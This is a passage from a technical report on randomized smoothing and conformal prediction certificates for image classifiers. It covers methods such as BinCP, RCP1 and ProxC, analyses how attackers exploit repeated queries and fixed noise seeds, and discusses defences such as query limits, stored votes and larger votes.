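Zargarbashi and Bojchevski reduced the number of noisy copies needed with BinCP, a method that turns each noisy score into a yes-or-no vote. A higher score means that a label fits better. For a clean input, a label enters the set if its score reaches a calibrated cut-off on at least a share p of the noisy copies, such as 60%. To allow for perturbations, BinCP lowers the required share from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which turns 60% into about 40% when r is 0.125 and σ is 0.25. BinCP does this calculation once for all inputs and labels, whereas earlier methods needed a separate bound for at least every calibration example or every test input.

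Yes-or-no votes also allow Clopper–Pearson bounds, which are tighter than the usual bounds for averages. BinCP divides a total error allowance η equally among the n calibration examples and the k possible labels, so each bound can fail with probability η/(n + k). The operator then calibrates for a coverage of 1 − γ + η. Yan and colleagues had avoided this kind of joint bound, but it turned out to be practical. On CIFAR-10, BinCP produced small sets with about 150 copies per input, while the sets from CAS, the best earlier method, grew considerably with fewer than 2,000 copies. On ImageNet, CAS returned every label with 2,000 copies and a target coverage of 90%.

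*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) presents RCP1, which runs ordinary conformal prediction on one noisy copy of each input, with a stricter coverage target. For a given input, let c be the probability, over its noise, that the prediction set contains the true label. A perturbation of length r can't reduce c below Φ(Φ⁻¹(c) − r/σ). This bound is convex in c, so by Jensen's inequality its average over inputs is at least its value at the average c. To keep 90% coverage at r = 0.25 with σ = 0.5, the operator therefore calibrates for 96.3%.

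RCP1 needs no allowance for sampling error because it never estimates a probability for an individual input, but it also guarantees less about each one. With RSCP+ and BinCP, if the set for a clean input contains the true label, a perturbation can remove that label only through sampling error. RCP1 guarantees coverage under attack only on average over the calibration examples, the new input and all the noise. Its sets for the same input can also differ quite a lot in size between runs.

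The average set size with one copy per image is similar to BinCP's with 64 to 128 copies. Processing 1,000 ImageNet images with a large vision model took an estimated 33 seconds with one copy per image and 71 minutes with 128.

### ProxC

In November 2026, Zargarbashi and colleagues used the same idea to replace the smoothing certificate. In their method, ProxC (short for "proxy certificate"), the system returns a single label. A fast test called the proxy then runs the classifier once on a noisy copy of the input and approves the label if its score is above a threshold λ. A false approval occurs when the proxy approves the label of a perturbed input but the clean input has a different label.

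The operator chooses λ using n unlabelled images, between 200 and 500 in the experiments.

1. Run the full smoothing certificate on each image to see whether it is safe at radius r.
2. Add noise once to each image and compute the score that the proxy would use.
3. Let K be the number of images that the proxy approves without a full certificate. Choose the lowest λ for which (1 + K)/(n + 1) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(γ) − r/σ), where γ is now the permitted rate of false approvals.

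With γ = 5%, r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the right-hand side is 2.7%, so K can be at most 12 if there are 500 images.

Calibrating on clean images is enough to cover attacked ones. If a clean image has a true certificate, no perturbation within r changes its label, so a false approval is impossible. If it has none, a perturbation may change the label and also raise the probability of approval, but the smoothing bound limits this rise. Lowering the permitted rate from 5% to 2.7% makes room for it. The resulting guarantee is

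E[max 1{g(x̃) ≠ g(x)} · P(the proxy approves x̃)] ≤ γ.

The maximum is over all perturbed versions x̃ within r of the clean input x, and the factor 1{…} is 1 if the label changes and 0 otherwise. P is a probability over the proxy's noise at x̃. E is an average over the calibration images, their noise and the future input x.

The maximum is inside E, so an attacker who knows the model and λ can choose the worst perturbation for each input. Because the maximum is outside P, the attacker has to choose before the proxy draws its noise, which must be new for every query. With CERTIFY, however, the attacker may see the certificate's noise before choosing the perturbation.

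The formula also assumes that the certificates used in calibration are all true. Allowing for their failure probability of 0.1% raises the limit from 5% to 5.1%. The system also gets its label from a vote of 50 noisy copies. This label can differ from g's, and the 5% doesn't include that error.

The table shows the results on ImageNet with γ = 5%, r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5. In the last row, the system runs the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an image.

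| Method | Images certified | Forward passes for certification | Forward passes including the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard smoothing | 70.06% | 1,950 | 2,000 |
| ProxC alone | 56.11% | 1 | 51 |
| ProxC, then smoothing | 72.35% | 779 | 829 |

ProxC's measured error rate was 2.29%, the difference between 72.35% and 70.06%, because it counts every image that the proxy approved without a full certificate. Some of these images may still be robust. In tests on attacked CIFAR-10 images, the average error rate also stayed below 5% at every radius.

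ProxC falls further behind smoothing at larger radii. At 0.5 it approves 29.01% of the ImageNet images, while smoothing certifies 54.65%. At 0.75 it approves none, while smoothing certifies 45.54%. The right-hand side of the calibration rule is 0.08% at that radius, so even with K = 0 the operator would need about 1,200 calibration images. A variant that uses 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image trails smoothing by less. With a vision transformer, it approved 38.9% of images at 0.75, compared with 59.8% for smoothing.

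### Comparing 5% with 0.1%

Smoothing's 0.1% limit on the false-approval probability applies to every input, even the hardest, while ProxC's 5% limit applies only to the average over typical inputs. Smoothing's limit therefore also holds for the average, where ProxC's limit is 50 times higher. Under ProxC, a single input could still have a false-approval probability of 100%. Both numbers are upper limits, so their ratio doesn't give the ratio of the actual error rates.

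Smoothing's limit is easy to lower, as the earlier calculations showed. Lowering ProxC's limit means rejecting more robust images along with the fragile ones, because most of its errors come from the proxy's imperfect separation of the two. On CIFAR-10 with r = 0.12, lowering γ from 5% to 2% reduced the share of approved images from 47.3% to 29.6%.

The 5% is also an average over calibration sets, although an operator normally calibrates only once. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 500 random calibration sets of 500 images each. At r = 0, the error rate averaged 5.00% with a standard deviation of 0.93 percentage points, so roughly half of the sets gave a rate above 5%. An operator who used one of those sets would keep the higher rate until recalibrating. Larger calibration sets reduce the standard deviation, to 0.45 points with 5,000 images.

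### Particular inputs and groups

As with CERTIFY, the share of approvals that are false can exceed the stated limit. The 5% limit is a share of all inputs, so if the proxy approves half of them, up to 10% of the approvals could be false. In the CIFAR-10 tests at r = 0.12, about 6% of approved images had no full certificate.

That share was 12% for cats and deer but 3.8% for ships. The proxy's score made a larger difference. The error rate was 10–11% among images that scored between 0.66 and 0.88, just above the threshold, and 0.1% among those in the top tenth of scores. So a user who knows the class or the score knows more about the risk than one who has only the marginal guarantee.

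An attacker can exploit these differences by choosing which clean pictures to submit. The guarantee allows any perturbation within r, but it assumes the clean inputs come from the same source as the calibration images. An attacker who submits only pictures from a weak class could succeed more than 5% of the time. The same can happen without an attacker if the mix of inputs changes, though the operator can recalibrate on a few recent unlabeled images.

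Calibrating a separate threshold for each class would control the average error within each class, but it would take much more data. At r = 0.25, the proxy needs at least 62 calibration images to approve anything, so the 1,000 ImageNet classes would need at least 62,000. Even then, the guarantee would hold only on average over the images in a class. A user who needs a guarantee for one specific image has to run the full certificate on it.

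ProxC is better suited to uses that can tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate. At r = 0.14, it correctly labels and approves 48.53% of ImageNet images. The best deterministic method in the paper's comparison reaches 41.2%, also with one pass for certification, but its certificates hold for every input, with no error rate.

The table compares the guarantees for a given noise level and radius.

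| Guarantee | Error it limits | Fixed | Random | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERTIFY | False certificate | Classifier, input | Noise for the certificate | Any input; any perturbation, even after the noise is known |
| Ordinary conformal prediction | Set misses the true label | Classifier | Calibration examples, new input and its label | None |
| RSCP with the ideal score | Set misses the true label | Classifier | Calibration examples, new input and its label | Any perturbation |
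| RSCP+ and BinCP | Set misses the true label | Classifier | Calibration examples, new input and its label, many noise draws for each | Any perturbation, chosen before its noise |
| RCP1 | Set misses the true label | Classifier | Calibration examples, new input and its label, one noise draw for each | Any perturbation, chosen before its noise |
| ProxC | Approval of a changed label | Classifier | Calibration inputs, new input, noise | Any perturbation, chosen before the proxy's noise |

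## What happens when an attacker can send the same input many times?

A correct certificate guarantees that no perturbation within its radius changes the prediction of the smoothed classifier g. A deployed system only estimates that prediction by a vote over random samples, and the vote has its own chance of error on every query. An attacker who can resend the same input therefore gets another chance at a wrong answer each time.

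### The vote inside the certified radius

In the running example, σ is 0.5, the lower limit on p_A is 0.98899 and the certified radius is 1.145. Suppose an attacker moves the picture by 1.0, well inside that radius. In the worst case, where f is linear, the probability of the certified label falls to

Φ(2.290 − 1.0/0.5) = Φ(0.290) = 0.614.

This is above one half, so g keeps its label, as the certificate guarantees. But 39% of the noisy copies now get the other label, so the majority label in a small sample can easily differ from g's.

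A plain vote returns the most common label among n noisy copies and never abstains. The table compares it with PREDICT at α = 0.001 for this perturbed picture. The probabilities are exact binomial values for votes of 100 copies and close approximations for votes of 1,000.

| Procedure | Certified label | Other label | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote of 100 | 98.7% | 0.78% | 0.55% (ties) |
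| PREDICT with 100 copies | 15% | 9 in a billion | 85% |
| Plain vote of 1,000 | practically 100% | 1 in 10 trillion | practically never |
| PREDICT with 1,000 copies | 99.996% | practically never | 0.004% |

The plain vote of 100 has an error rate of 0.78%, so an attacker who sends it the same picture 100 times has a 54% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. With votes of 1,000, even a billion attempts would almost certainly all fail.

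PREDICT with 100 copies almost never returns the wrong label here because that would take 67 votes for a label with a probability of 0.386. It mostly abstains, which may itself be harmful. The attacker does better closer to the edge of the ball, where the two labels are nearly tied. There, a plain vote is wrong nearly half the time, and PREDICT returns the wrong label about once in 2,300 queries.

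### Why adaptive attackers can't beat α

Real attackers choose each input based on the answers so far. This doesn't let them succeed more often than α implies, provided that the system draws fresh noise for each query. The proof applies to both PREDICT and CERTIFY. Suppose the attacker makes T queries.

1. Just before query t, collect everything the attacker could know: the model, all earlier inputs and answers, and even the noise that the system used for them. Call this the history.
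2. The attacker chooses the input x_t on the basis of the history. Given the history, x_t is therefore a fixed input. (If the attacker also tosses coins, include the results in the history.)
3. The system now draws noise that is independent of the history. The guarantee holds for every fixed input, so the probability of a failure on this query, given the history, is at most α.
4. This is true for every possible history, so it is also true on average. Expected values add, so the expected number of failures over all T queries is at most αT.

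Because step 3 holds whatever happened in earlier queries, an attacker can't choose inputs that make a large number of failures more likely than in T independent trials that each fail with probability α. For 10,000 queries at α = 0.001, the number of failures is at most 21 with probability at least 99.9%, the same limit as for a test set of that size. Choosing when to stop doesn't help either. An attacker who keeps going until the first failure needs at least 1/α queries on average, which is 1,000 at the usual α = 0.001.

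PREDICT fails when it returns a label that differs from g(x_t). A thousand queries at α = 0.001 produce at most one failure on average. A plain vote has no α, and its error probability can be close to one half, so the proof gives no useful limit on its errors.

For CERTIFY, a failure is a false certificate. If a platform accepts a picture only when CERTIFY returns a large enough radius, an attacker can keep resubmitting a picture that isn't robust at that radius. Each attempt succeeds with a probability of at most 0.1%, but over 1,000 attempts the chance of at least one success could be as high as 63%.

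The attacker can get close to that figure only with a picture that just misses the requirement. In the earlier linear example with p_A = 0.99, the true radius is 1.163. A platform that required 1.173 would accept the picture about once in a million submissions. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture, and at that speed a million runs would take about three and a half years on one graphics card.

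### The Nag Factor

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied an attacker who keeps resending the same input until the classifier gets it wrong. The attacker sees only the returned label and needs only one success. They call this the Nag Factor, a term from research on children who pester their parents for things until they get them.

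They used the CIFAR-10 test images and a base classifier trained on noisy images. They ran the classifier on 100,000 noisy copies of each image, shuffled the results, and divided them into groups of n. The most common label in each group counted as one prediction, so n = 100 gave 1,000 predictions per image. From these they calculated p, the probability that a single prediction is correct for that image, and pᴺ, the probability that N predictions in a row are all correct. For comparison, they built a deterministic version that uses the same noise for every query, so it always gives the same answer for the same image.

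Lucas and colleagues found that the randomized version's accuracy fell as the number of attempts grew, while the deterministic version's stayed constant. Randomized smoothing was less robust at every vote size they tried, including n = 100. They conclude that designers should avoid randomness in deployed defences where possible.

They also offer a short argument for why this must happen. It says that pᴺ ≤ q for each input, where q is the accuracy of the deterministic version on that input. As a statement about single inputs this is wrong. With the noise fixed, the answer is either right or wrong, so q is 1 or 0. If p is 0.9 and the fixed noise happens to give a wrong answer, q is 0 and pᴺ is larger. The correct version is an average over inputs and over the choice of the fixed noise:

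E[pᴺ] ≤ E[p] = E[q].

For example, if two images have p = 0.9 and p = 0.6, the deterministic version gets 75% of them right on average, however many times the attacker sends them. The randomized version has a 35% chance of getting the first image right ten times in a row and a 0.6% chance for the second, an average of about 18%.

The experiment provides limited evidence about certificates for two reasons. First, it used ordinary, unperturbed test images, so it measures how often the vote errs on images where the vote was already close. An attacker could do more damage by first moving an image towards the boundary. Second, the predictions were plain votes, whereas PREDICT would abstain on many of the close votes that produced the errors, and its error rate relative to g would stay below α.

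Later work applied the idea to diffusion-based purification, a defence that adds noise to an image, removes it with a diffusion model, and then classifies the result, usually just once. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) ran one such defence, DiffPure, ten times on each of 512 CIFAR-10 images. Without any attack, 90.98% of the answers were correct on average, and 76.56% of the images were classified correctly all ten times. If every image had the same 90.98% chance of a correct answer each time, that share would have been about 39%. The errors therefore come mostly from a minority of borderline images, so the accuracy after N attempts can't be calculated from the average accuracy alone.

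With perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel value, the average fell to 42.54% and the share of images that survived all ten attempts fell to 22.66%. Wang and colleagues also prove that an unbiased estimate of robustness against M attempts requires testing each image at least M times. With fewer tests, the standard estimate is too optimistic. With only one test, an image with p = 0.9 looks perfectly safe 90% of the time, although it would survive ten attempts only 35% of the time.

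### Attackers who search for the boundary

The same randomness can also get in an attacker's way. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack*, start from the gap between g and the sampled vote. Since no input fools such a vote every time, they redefine an adversarial example as one that succeeds with at least a given probability. In their definition, x_a is an adversarial example of level P_a for the picture x if

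P(the vote at x_a differs from g(x)) ≥ P_a.

Attackers will probably want a level above one half, which requires going past the boundary of g, and therefore past the certified radius if the certificate is true. *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples*, a 2023 paper, develops this idea further.

 That paper uses the mathematics of smoothing on the attacker's behalf, to guarantee that inputs drawn from a chosen random distribution will consistently get a wrong label.)

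Maho and colleagues then attacked smoothed ImageNet classifiers on 200 images, using three methods that rely only on the returned label, with up to 2,000 queries per image. Such attacks typically begin with a binary search. They take a wrongly labelled picture, move it halfway towards the original, check the label, and repeat until they find the boundary. Some then query many nearby points to work out which way the boundary faces. One wrong answer can send the search to the wrong place, and a vote over few noisy samples often gives wrong answers near the boundary.

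All three attacks needed larger perturbations when the vote used fewer noisy copies. The average perturbation was at least 30 times the certified radius. That factor reflects the attacks more than the certificates, since the attack by Cohen and colleagues, which used information from inside the network, often succeeded at only twice the radius. To save computation, Maho and colleagues counted an attack as successful if at least a share P_a of the noisy copies in a vote got the wrong label. When P_a is above one half, this is stricter than their own definition.

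Small votes helped the attacker in one paper and the defender in the other because the two attackers have different goals. In the running example with votes of 100, a patient attacker needs only a 0.78% chance of success per try, which the worst-case classifier already allows at a distance of 1.0. An attacker who wants to succeed 80% of the time must go to about 1.204, beyond the boundary at 1.145, and must find the right direction using unreliable answers. Small votes make the answers more random on both sides of the boundary, which gives the first attacker more lucky successes and the second more misleading information.

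The protection against searching also depends on how many queries the attacker can make. *PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) adapts HopSkipJump, one of the three attacks, to noisy answers. It estimates how noisy the answers are at each stage and makes as many queries as it needs. On MNIST, changing 5% of the answers at random almost quadrupled the perturbation that HopSkipJump needed, but had no visible effect on the new attack. PopSkipJump did equally well against several randomized defences, including one that classifies a single noisy copy, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conclude that these defences add almost no robustness. At high noise levels the attack could take a million queries, 500 times the limit that Maho and colleagues set. Small votes therefore increase the number of queries an attacker needs without moving the boundary.

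### Larger votes and a required margin

The most direct way to reduce wrong answers inside the certified radius is to use more noisy copies in each vote. At a distance of 1.0 in the running example, every 86 or so additional copies reduce the error rate of a plain vote by a factor of ten. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) found that even very small votes help. Under its attack on DiffPure, 17.19% of CIFAR-10 images survived ten separate classifications, while 39.45% survived when the system took a majority vote of the ten. The result of a vote of ten is still quite random, so an attacker can still benefit from resubmitting the same input, though less than without the vote.

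A larger vote brings the system closer to g, including where g is wrong. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) reports that, for purification defences, a larger vote makes correct classification more likely for images that most trials classify correctly and less likely for those that most trials misclassify. Kassis and colleagues also built an attack that makes smooth changes across many pixels, limited by visual similarity instead of a fixed distance. At most 3.13% of CIFAR-10 images survived this attack, even with votes of 128.

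No fixed number of copies is enough all the way to the edge of the certified ball, because the two labels can be arbitrarily close to a tie there. The operator can solve this by promising a slightly smaller radius. Cohen and colleagues suggest a version of their theorem that keeps the leading label ahead by some margin, and the formula for the worst case already provides one. If CERTIFY's lower limit is correct and its radius is R, the label's probability at a distance r is at least Φ((R − r)/σ). For this to be at least τ, r can be at most

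R − σΦ⁻¹(τ).

The operator chooses τ so that a vote of n copies is wrong with probability at most β. The table shows the result for the running example with β set to one in a million, counting ties as errors.

| Copies per answer | Required probability τ | Radius for the sampled vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.729 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 0.575 | 1.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.524 | 1.12 |

This produces a guarantee for the answers that users receive. CERTIFY's lower limit has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. If the limit is correct, then for any input within 1.05 of the picture, each vote of 1,000 copies has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, whatever the attacker has learned from earlier votes. Over 1,000 queries, the probability of any wrong answer is therefore at most 0.1% + 0.1% = 0.2%, because the certificate's failure probability is counted once and the vote's error probability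 is added for every query.

### A smaller α

Since the expected number of failures is at most αT, an operator who expects T queries can divide α by T. For CERTIFY, this reduces the radius only slightly. In the running example, allowing for 1,000 submissions reduces it by less than 1%.

Lowering α increases abstentions much more when PREDICT uses few copies. With 100 copies, α = 10⁻⁶ raises the number of votes needed from 67 to 75. At a distance of 1.0, PREDICT would then abstain on 99.7% of queries instead of 85%. With 1,000 copies it would abstain on only about 0.9%, so a smaller α works best with more copies.

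### Query limits

Limiting the number of queries gives the operator a definite T to plan for. Wang and colleagues have login systems in mind, where a single success is valuable to an attacker. They advise defenders to test each image at least as many times as an attacker could submit it. Their experiments used ten attempts.

Kassis and colleagues object that many systems can't enforce such a limit. A filter for spam or phishing typically handles each message separately and keeps no record of who has tried what, so attackers can retry as often as they like. A limit per account also fails if attackers can open more accounts, and a limit per picture fails if they can change one pixel slightly between attempts. The T in αT has to include all of these queries.

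### Remembered answers

A system can also store its answer to each input and return it whenever that input comes back, which stops an attacker who only resends the same input. Developers of other defences have chosen fixed answers for this reason. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), which protects classifiers that reveal their confidence scores, avoids a randomized version because an attacker could repeat a query until two different outputs appeared, usually within a few tries. *ADS-C* (2026), a method for stopping competitors from training copies of a model on its outputs, notes that repetition can undo any defence that randomizes each query separately.

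*ADS-C* also acknowledges the disadvantage that the same inputs stay wrong permanently. With smoothing, an attacker can send slightly different versions of a picture, each with its own fresh noise, until one gets a wrong answer, and then keep sending that version. The expected number of distinct inputs with wrong answers is still at most α times the number of distinct inputs, but αT no longer limits the expected number of wrong answers, which can be far larger. If errors occur at the maximum rate of 0.1%, an attacker with 10,000 queries needs about 1,000 to find a wrong answer and can repeat that input for the remaining 9,000. With fresh noise for every query, the expected number of wrong answers would be at most 10.

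Storing the votes is safer than storing the answer. Each time an input returns, the system draws more noisy copies, adds their votes to the stored ones, and decides from the total. A confidence sequence, which remains valid however often the operator looks at the votes, keeps the total failure probability for that input at α no matter how many times the attacker resends it. Each resend also makes the system's estimate more accurate. Near-copies of an input still count as new inputs, so the operator also has to divide α among them.

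## What happens when the noise is fixed in advance?

An operator can draw n noise vectors once and add the same n vectors to every picture. The vote is then a deterministic function of the picture. The failure probability α still applies to pictures chosen independently of the noise, but an attacker who knows the noise can search for a picture on which the system fails.

Let ε₁, …, εₙ be the fixed vectors, and let h(x) be the label that f gives most often on x + ε₁, …, x + εₙ. Lucas and colleagues call this Deterministic Smoothing. The operator only has to store a seed and reset the random number generator to it before every prediction. Like g, h is deterministic, but it uses only n noise draws instead of averaging over all possible noise, so the two can disagree where the vote is close.

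### What the operator gains

Sending the same picture again returns the same answer, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating a query. An auditor can also rerun any past decision and get the same votes.

Deterministic systems are easier to test too. Lucas and colleagues ran a grid search, which checks small slices of the input space point by point, and compared the results with those of a gradient attack, which follows the slope of the network's error. One run of the gradient attack found 92% of the pictures known to be vulnerable on an undefended network. It found only 63% on a deterministic defence called k-Winners-Take-All, while the grid search found 95%. The defence hid adversarial examples from gradient attacks without removing them. Random answers make such comparisons harder, so they recommend that anyone who proposes a randomized defence also test a deterministic version.

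### Attacks on fixed noise

Lucas and colleagues attacked random and deterministic versions of three defences on CIFAR-10 to find out whether randomness itself protects a classifier. With smoothing, the two versions were equally robust once the vote used about five noisy copies. With a defence that refines noisy pictures using an energy-based model, the two versions were nearly identical.

The third defence was DiffPure, the diffusion-based purification method from the previous section. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with new noise for each run and 67% with a single fixed seed. Alternating between two seeds raised it to 83%, and three seeds matched the accuracy with new noise. Lucas and colleagues concluded that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the denoising, since 67% is about three quarters of 88%.

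Later work found much larger drops. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, gave the attacker all the noise the defence would use. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, ran a similar test. The table shows accuracy under attack.

| Experiment | Noise unknown to the attacker | Same noise in attack and test |
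|---|---|---|
| Lucas and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 88% | 67% |
| Liu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 47.3% | 16.8% |
| Liu and Wei, CIFAR-10 | 71.9% | 23.7% |
| Liu and Wei, ImageNet | 63.7% | 29.5% |

The attacks differed, so the numbers can be compared only within a row. The experiments may also have fixed different parts of the noise. Purification can add noise at the start and again during the denoising steps. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 47.3% to 45.4% when the attacker knew only the initial noise, and to 35.3% when the attacker knew only the later noise. Lucas and colleagues describe the initial noise as DiffPure's only random component, so their deterministic version may have left some of the later noise random.

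Purification defenses usually classify each image from a single noisy run, and the best attack depends heavily on the noise in that run. When Liu and Wei optimized perturbations for one seed and tested them on another, the CIFAR-10 classifier still labelled 77.4% of the images correctly. The perturbations optimized for the two seeds had an average correlation of only 0.08.

Smoothing takes a vote over many noise vectors, so a perturbation has to work against many of them at once. An experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that this is harder than working against one, even when the attacker knows all the noise. They computed one perturbation against 128 known sets of noise, and it raised the network's error much less than a perturbation computed against a single set. This fits the finding that fixing the noise made little difference to smoothing, although a stronger attack on known noise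 might still do better.

### What α means for a fixed seed

Suppose the operator draws the seed at random and runs PREDICT with the resulting noise. For any picture x chosen independently of the seed, PREDICT returns a label other than g(x) with probability at most α. The usual proof applies because, given x, the n noise vectors are still ordinary Gaussian draws. CERTIFY's guarantee holds for the same reason. In both cases, the probability is over the single draw of the seed.

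When the noise is fixed in advance, a picture that gets the wrong label once gets it on every query. In the previous section's example, f returned the certified label on 61.4% of the noisy copies of a perturbed picture, and a plain vote of 100 copies chose the other label 0.78% of the time. With fresh noise, 0.78% of queries with that picture get the wrong label, whereas with fixed noise, 0.78% of seeds give the wrong label on every such query and the other seeds never do, apart from the few that produce a tie.

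Failures also affect many pictures at once, which is easiest to see when f is linear. Only the component of each noise vector towards the boundary matters, and it equals σzᵢ, where zᵢ is drawn from a standard Gaussian. A picture at distance d from the boundary keeps its label if more than half of the zᵢ are below d/σ. The function h is therefore linear too, with its boundary shifted by σ times the median of the zᵢ. With σ = 0.5, the shift is typically about 0.06 for 100 copies and 0.002 for 100,000. Every picture between the old and new boundaries gets the wrong label.

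CERTIFY's results are linked in the same way. Two images at the same distance from the boundary get the same count, so their certificates are either both true or both false. The false certificates in a test set can therefore all occur under the same unlucky seed.

Lucas and colleagues write that a certificate "can no longer be justified" if the seed is fixed and the attacker knows it. This is correct for pictures the attacker supplies. But if CERTIFY runs on a photograph taken without regard to the seed, its guarantee still holds, and a correct certificate stays correct if the seed is published afterwards.

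That exception doesn't help most deployed systems. As Zargarbashi and colleagues note, a system normally certifies the picture it receives, which an attacker may already have altered. An attacker who knows the seed can choose a picture that suits the noise. Even if the operator certified the original photograph beforehand, the attacker can search within the certified radius for an altered picture on which h differs from g.

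### From each picture to every picture

The guarantee for a fixed seed applies to each picture separately:

for each x, P(the system fails at x) ≤ α.

An operator who publishes the seed needs a stronger guarantee, which covers all pictures together:

P(there is an x at which the system fails) ≤ α.

In both formulas, P is a probability over the draw of the seed. Under the weaker guarantee, every seed could have some pictures on which the system fails, as long as it fails on any given picture under only a few seeds.

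An attacker who has a copy of f and knows the noise can compute the system's answers to K candidate pictures on their own computer and submit only one that fails. By the union bound, the probability that at least one candidate fails is at most Kα. For 1,000 candidates at α = 0.001, this bound is 1, so it guarantees nothing. If the failures were independent and each had probability α, 5,000 candidates would give the attacker a 99.3% chance of finding at least one. Query limits wouldn't help, because the operator would see only one query, and the chosen picture would keep working because the noise is fixed.

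How much the search helps depends on f. If f is linear, all candidates share the same shifted boundary, so knowing the noise reduces the change the attacker needs to make by only the length of the shift. At the other extreme, f could be so erratic that even tiny changes to a picture produce practically independent votes. If such an f returned label A on 61.4% of noisy copies throughout a neighbourhood, the attacker would need to try about 128 candidates on average to beat a vote of 100 noisy copies. Gradient attacks can be more efficient than trying candidates at random.

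The same problem can arise without an attacker. One variant of ProxC, the fast test by Zargarbashi and colleagues, uses many noisy copies of each calibration image to choose its approval threshold. Choosing and checking a threshold on the same noise would favour thresholds that happened to suit that noise. The method therefore checks the chosen threshold with new noise and approves nothing if the check fails.

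Trying several seeds and keeping the one with the largest radius has the same effect as keeping the best of several runs. With p_A = 0.99 and 100,000 copies, a developer who tried 1,000 seeds would have about a 61% chance of getting an overestimate. The stated α is also invalid if the developer trains f on the fixed noise vectors or uses them to choose between versions of f.

### The price of a guarantee for every picture

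With enough noisy copies, a fixed seed can be safe for all images at once, even if the attacker knows the seed. The calculation below, which is original to this report, estimates how many copies are needed for 32 by 32 pixel colour images with 8-bit values and ten labels.

1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed share of votes for one label on one picture differs from its true probability by more than t with probability at most 2·exp(−2nt²).
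2. Each picture has 3,072 values of 8 bits each, or 24,576 bits in total. There are therefore 2 to the power of 24,576 possible pictures, which is about 10 to the power of 7,398.
3. With ten labels per picture, the union bound multiplies the probability from step 1 by ten times the number of pictures. For the result to be at most α, the number of copies must satisfy

n ≥ [ln(20/α) + 24,576 · ln 2] / (2t²).

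For t = 0.05 and α = 0.001, this is (9.9 + 17,034.8)/0.005, or about 3.4 million copies. The same precision for a single picture takes about 2,000, so the guarantee for every picture takes roughly 1,700 times as many copies. This factor is modest for so many pictures because their number enters the formula only through its logarithm.

With probability at least 99.9% over the choice of seed, h then agrees with g on every possible picture where the top label leads the runner-up by more than 0.10. This holds even if the attacker knows the seed and searches for as long as they like.

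Clopper–Pearson limits are tighter than those from Hoeffding's inequality when the vote is lopsided. The table applies the Clopper–Pearson limits to the running example, in which 99% of the votes go to the guessed label and σ is 0.5. To cover every picture and label, the calculation divides α = 0.001 by ten times the number of possible pictures.

| Copies | Guarantee | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
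| 100,000 | This picture only | 1.145 |
| 100,000 | Every picture | 0.44 |
| 3.4 million | Every picture | 0.99 |

A fixed set of 100,000 noise vectors can support certificates that hold for all pictures simultaneously, but in this example the radius shrinks by more than half. The system has to round every input to 8-bit values before adding the noise, because the calculation covers only those values.

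Larger pictures take more computation. For ImageNet, with pictures of 224 by 224 pixels and 1,000 possible labels, a precision of 0.05 would require about 167 million noisy copies. At the certification speed that Cohen and colleagues reported, this would take around 51 hours per picture.

The union bound can greatly overestimate the number of copies needed, because it ignores the similarity between votes on neighbouring pictures. For a linear f with two labels, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits the error of an entire empirical distribution, shows that about 1,500 copies give a precision of 0.05 on every picture at once. A neural network presumably needs between 1,500 and 3.4 million copies, but narrowing that range would require knowing how erratically its answers can change.

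### Smoothing without sampling

Another solution is to avoid sampling. "De-randomized" smoothing uses noise that can take only a few values, so the probabilities can be computed exactly and there is no random seed to keep secret. Voráček cites a 2021 method by Levine and Feizi, who designed noise for perturbations measured by the sum of the absolute pixel changes.

De-randomized methods need sets of noise values that still overlap after a shift, so a fixed list of Gaussian vectors is unsuitable. The theorem behind the certified radius depends on the overlap between the noise around x and the noise around x + δ. Two Gaussian distributions overlap heavily when δ is small, but two copies of a finite list of Gaussian vectors, one shifted by δ, almost never share a point. A function f could therefore return A at every noisy copy of x and another label at every noisy copy of x + δ. If the list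 itself defined the smoothed classifier, the general argument would give a radius of zero.

The networks with deterministic certificates mentioned earlier need no noise. In the ImageNet comparison by Zargarbashi and colleagues at radius 0.14, the best of them had a certified accuracy about 15 percentage points lower than standard smoothing with a different network.

### Secret seeds, keyed seeds and fresh noise

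An operator who wants repeatable answers without millions of copies could keep the seed secret. The guarantee for each picture then covers any attack planned in advance. But every answer reveals something about the noise, so an attacker who uses earlier answers to choose the next picture is no longer choosing independently of the seed. Fixed noise also makes answers near the boundary consistent, which removes the misleading answers that hindered the searches by Maho and colleagues.

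Counting the possible answers bounds how much an attacker can learn from them. Suppose the system returns one of ten labels, and the attacker settles on a strategy before making any queries. The first picture is fixed, the second depends on one answer and so has at most ten possibilities, and the third has at most 100. Over T queries, the strategy can reach fewer than 10ᵀ different pictures, and the union bound can cover them all. By the formula above, at α = 0.001, 100,000 copies keep every vote share within 0.05 of its true probability for about 210 queries. For more queries at the same α and precision, this argument gives no guarantee.

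The attacker might also work out the seed. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion values. An attacker with a copy of f and enough computing power could calculate the answer each seed would produce on a nearly tied picture and discard the seeds whose answer differs from the real one. If each answer eliminated half of the remaining seeds, about 32 answers would be enough. A cryptographic generator with a long random key prevents this, but machine learning software is often designed for speed. Dahiya and colleagues note that the default generator in PyTorch, a popular software library, uses a deliberately weakened cipher.

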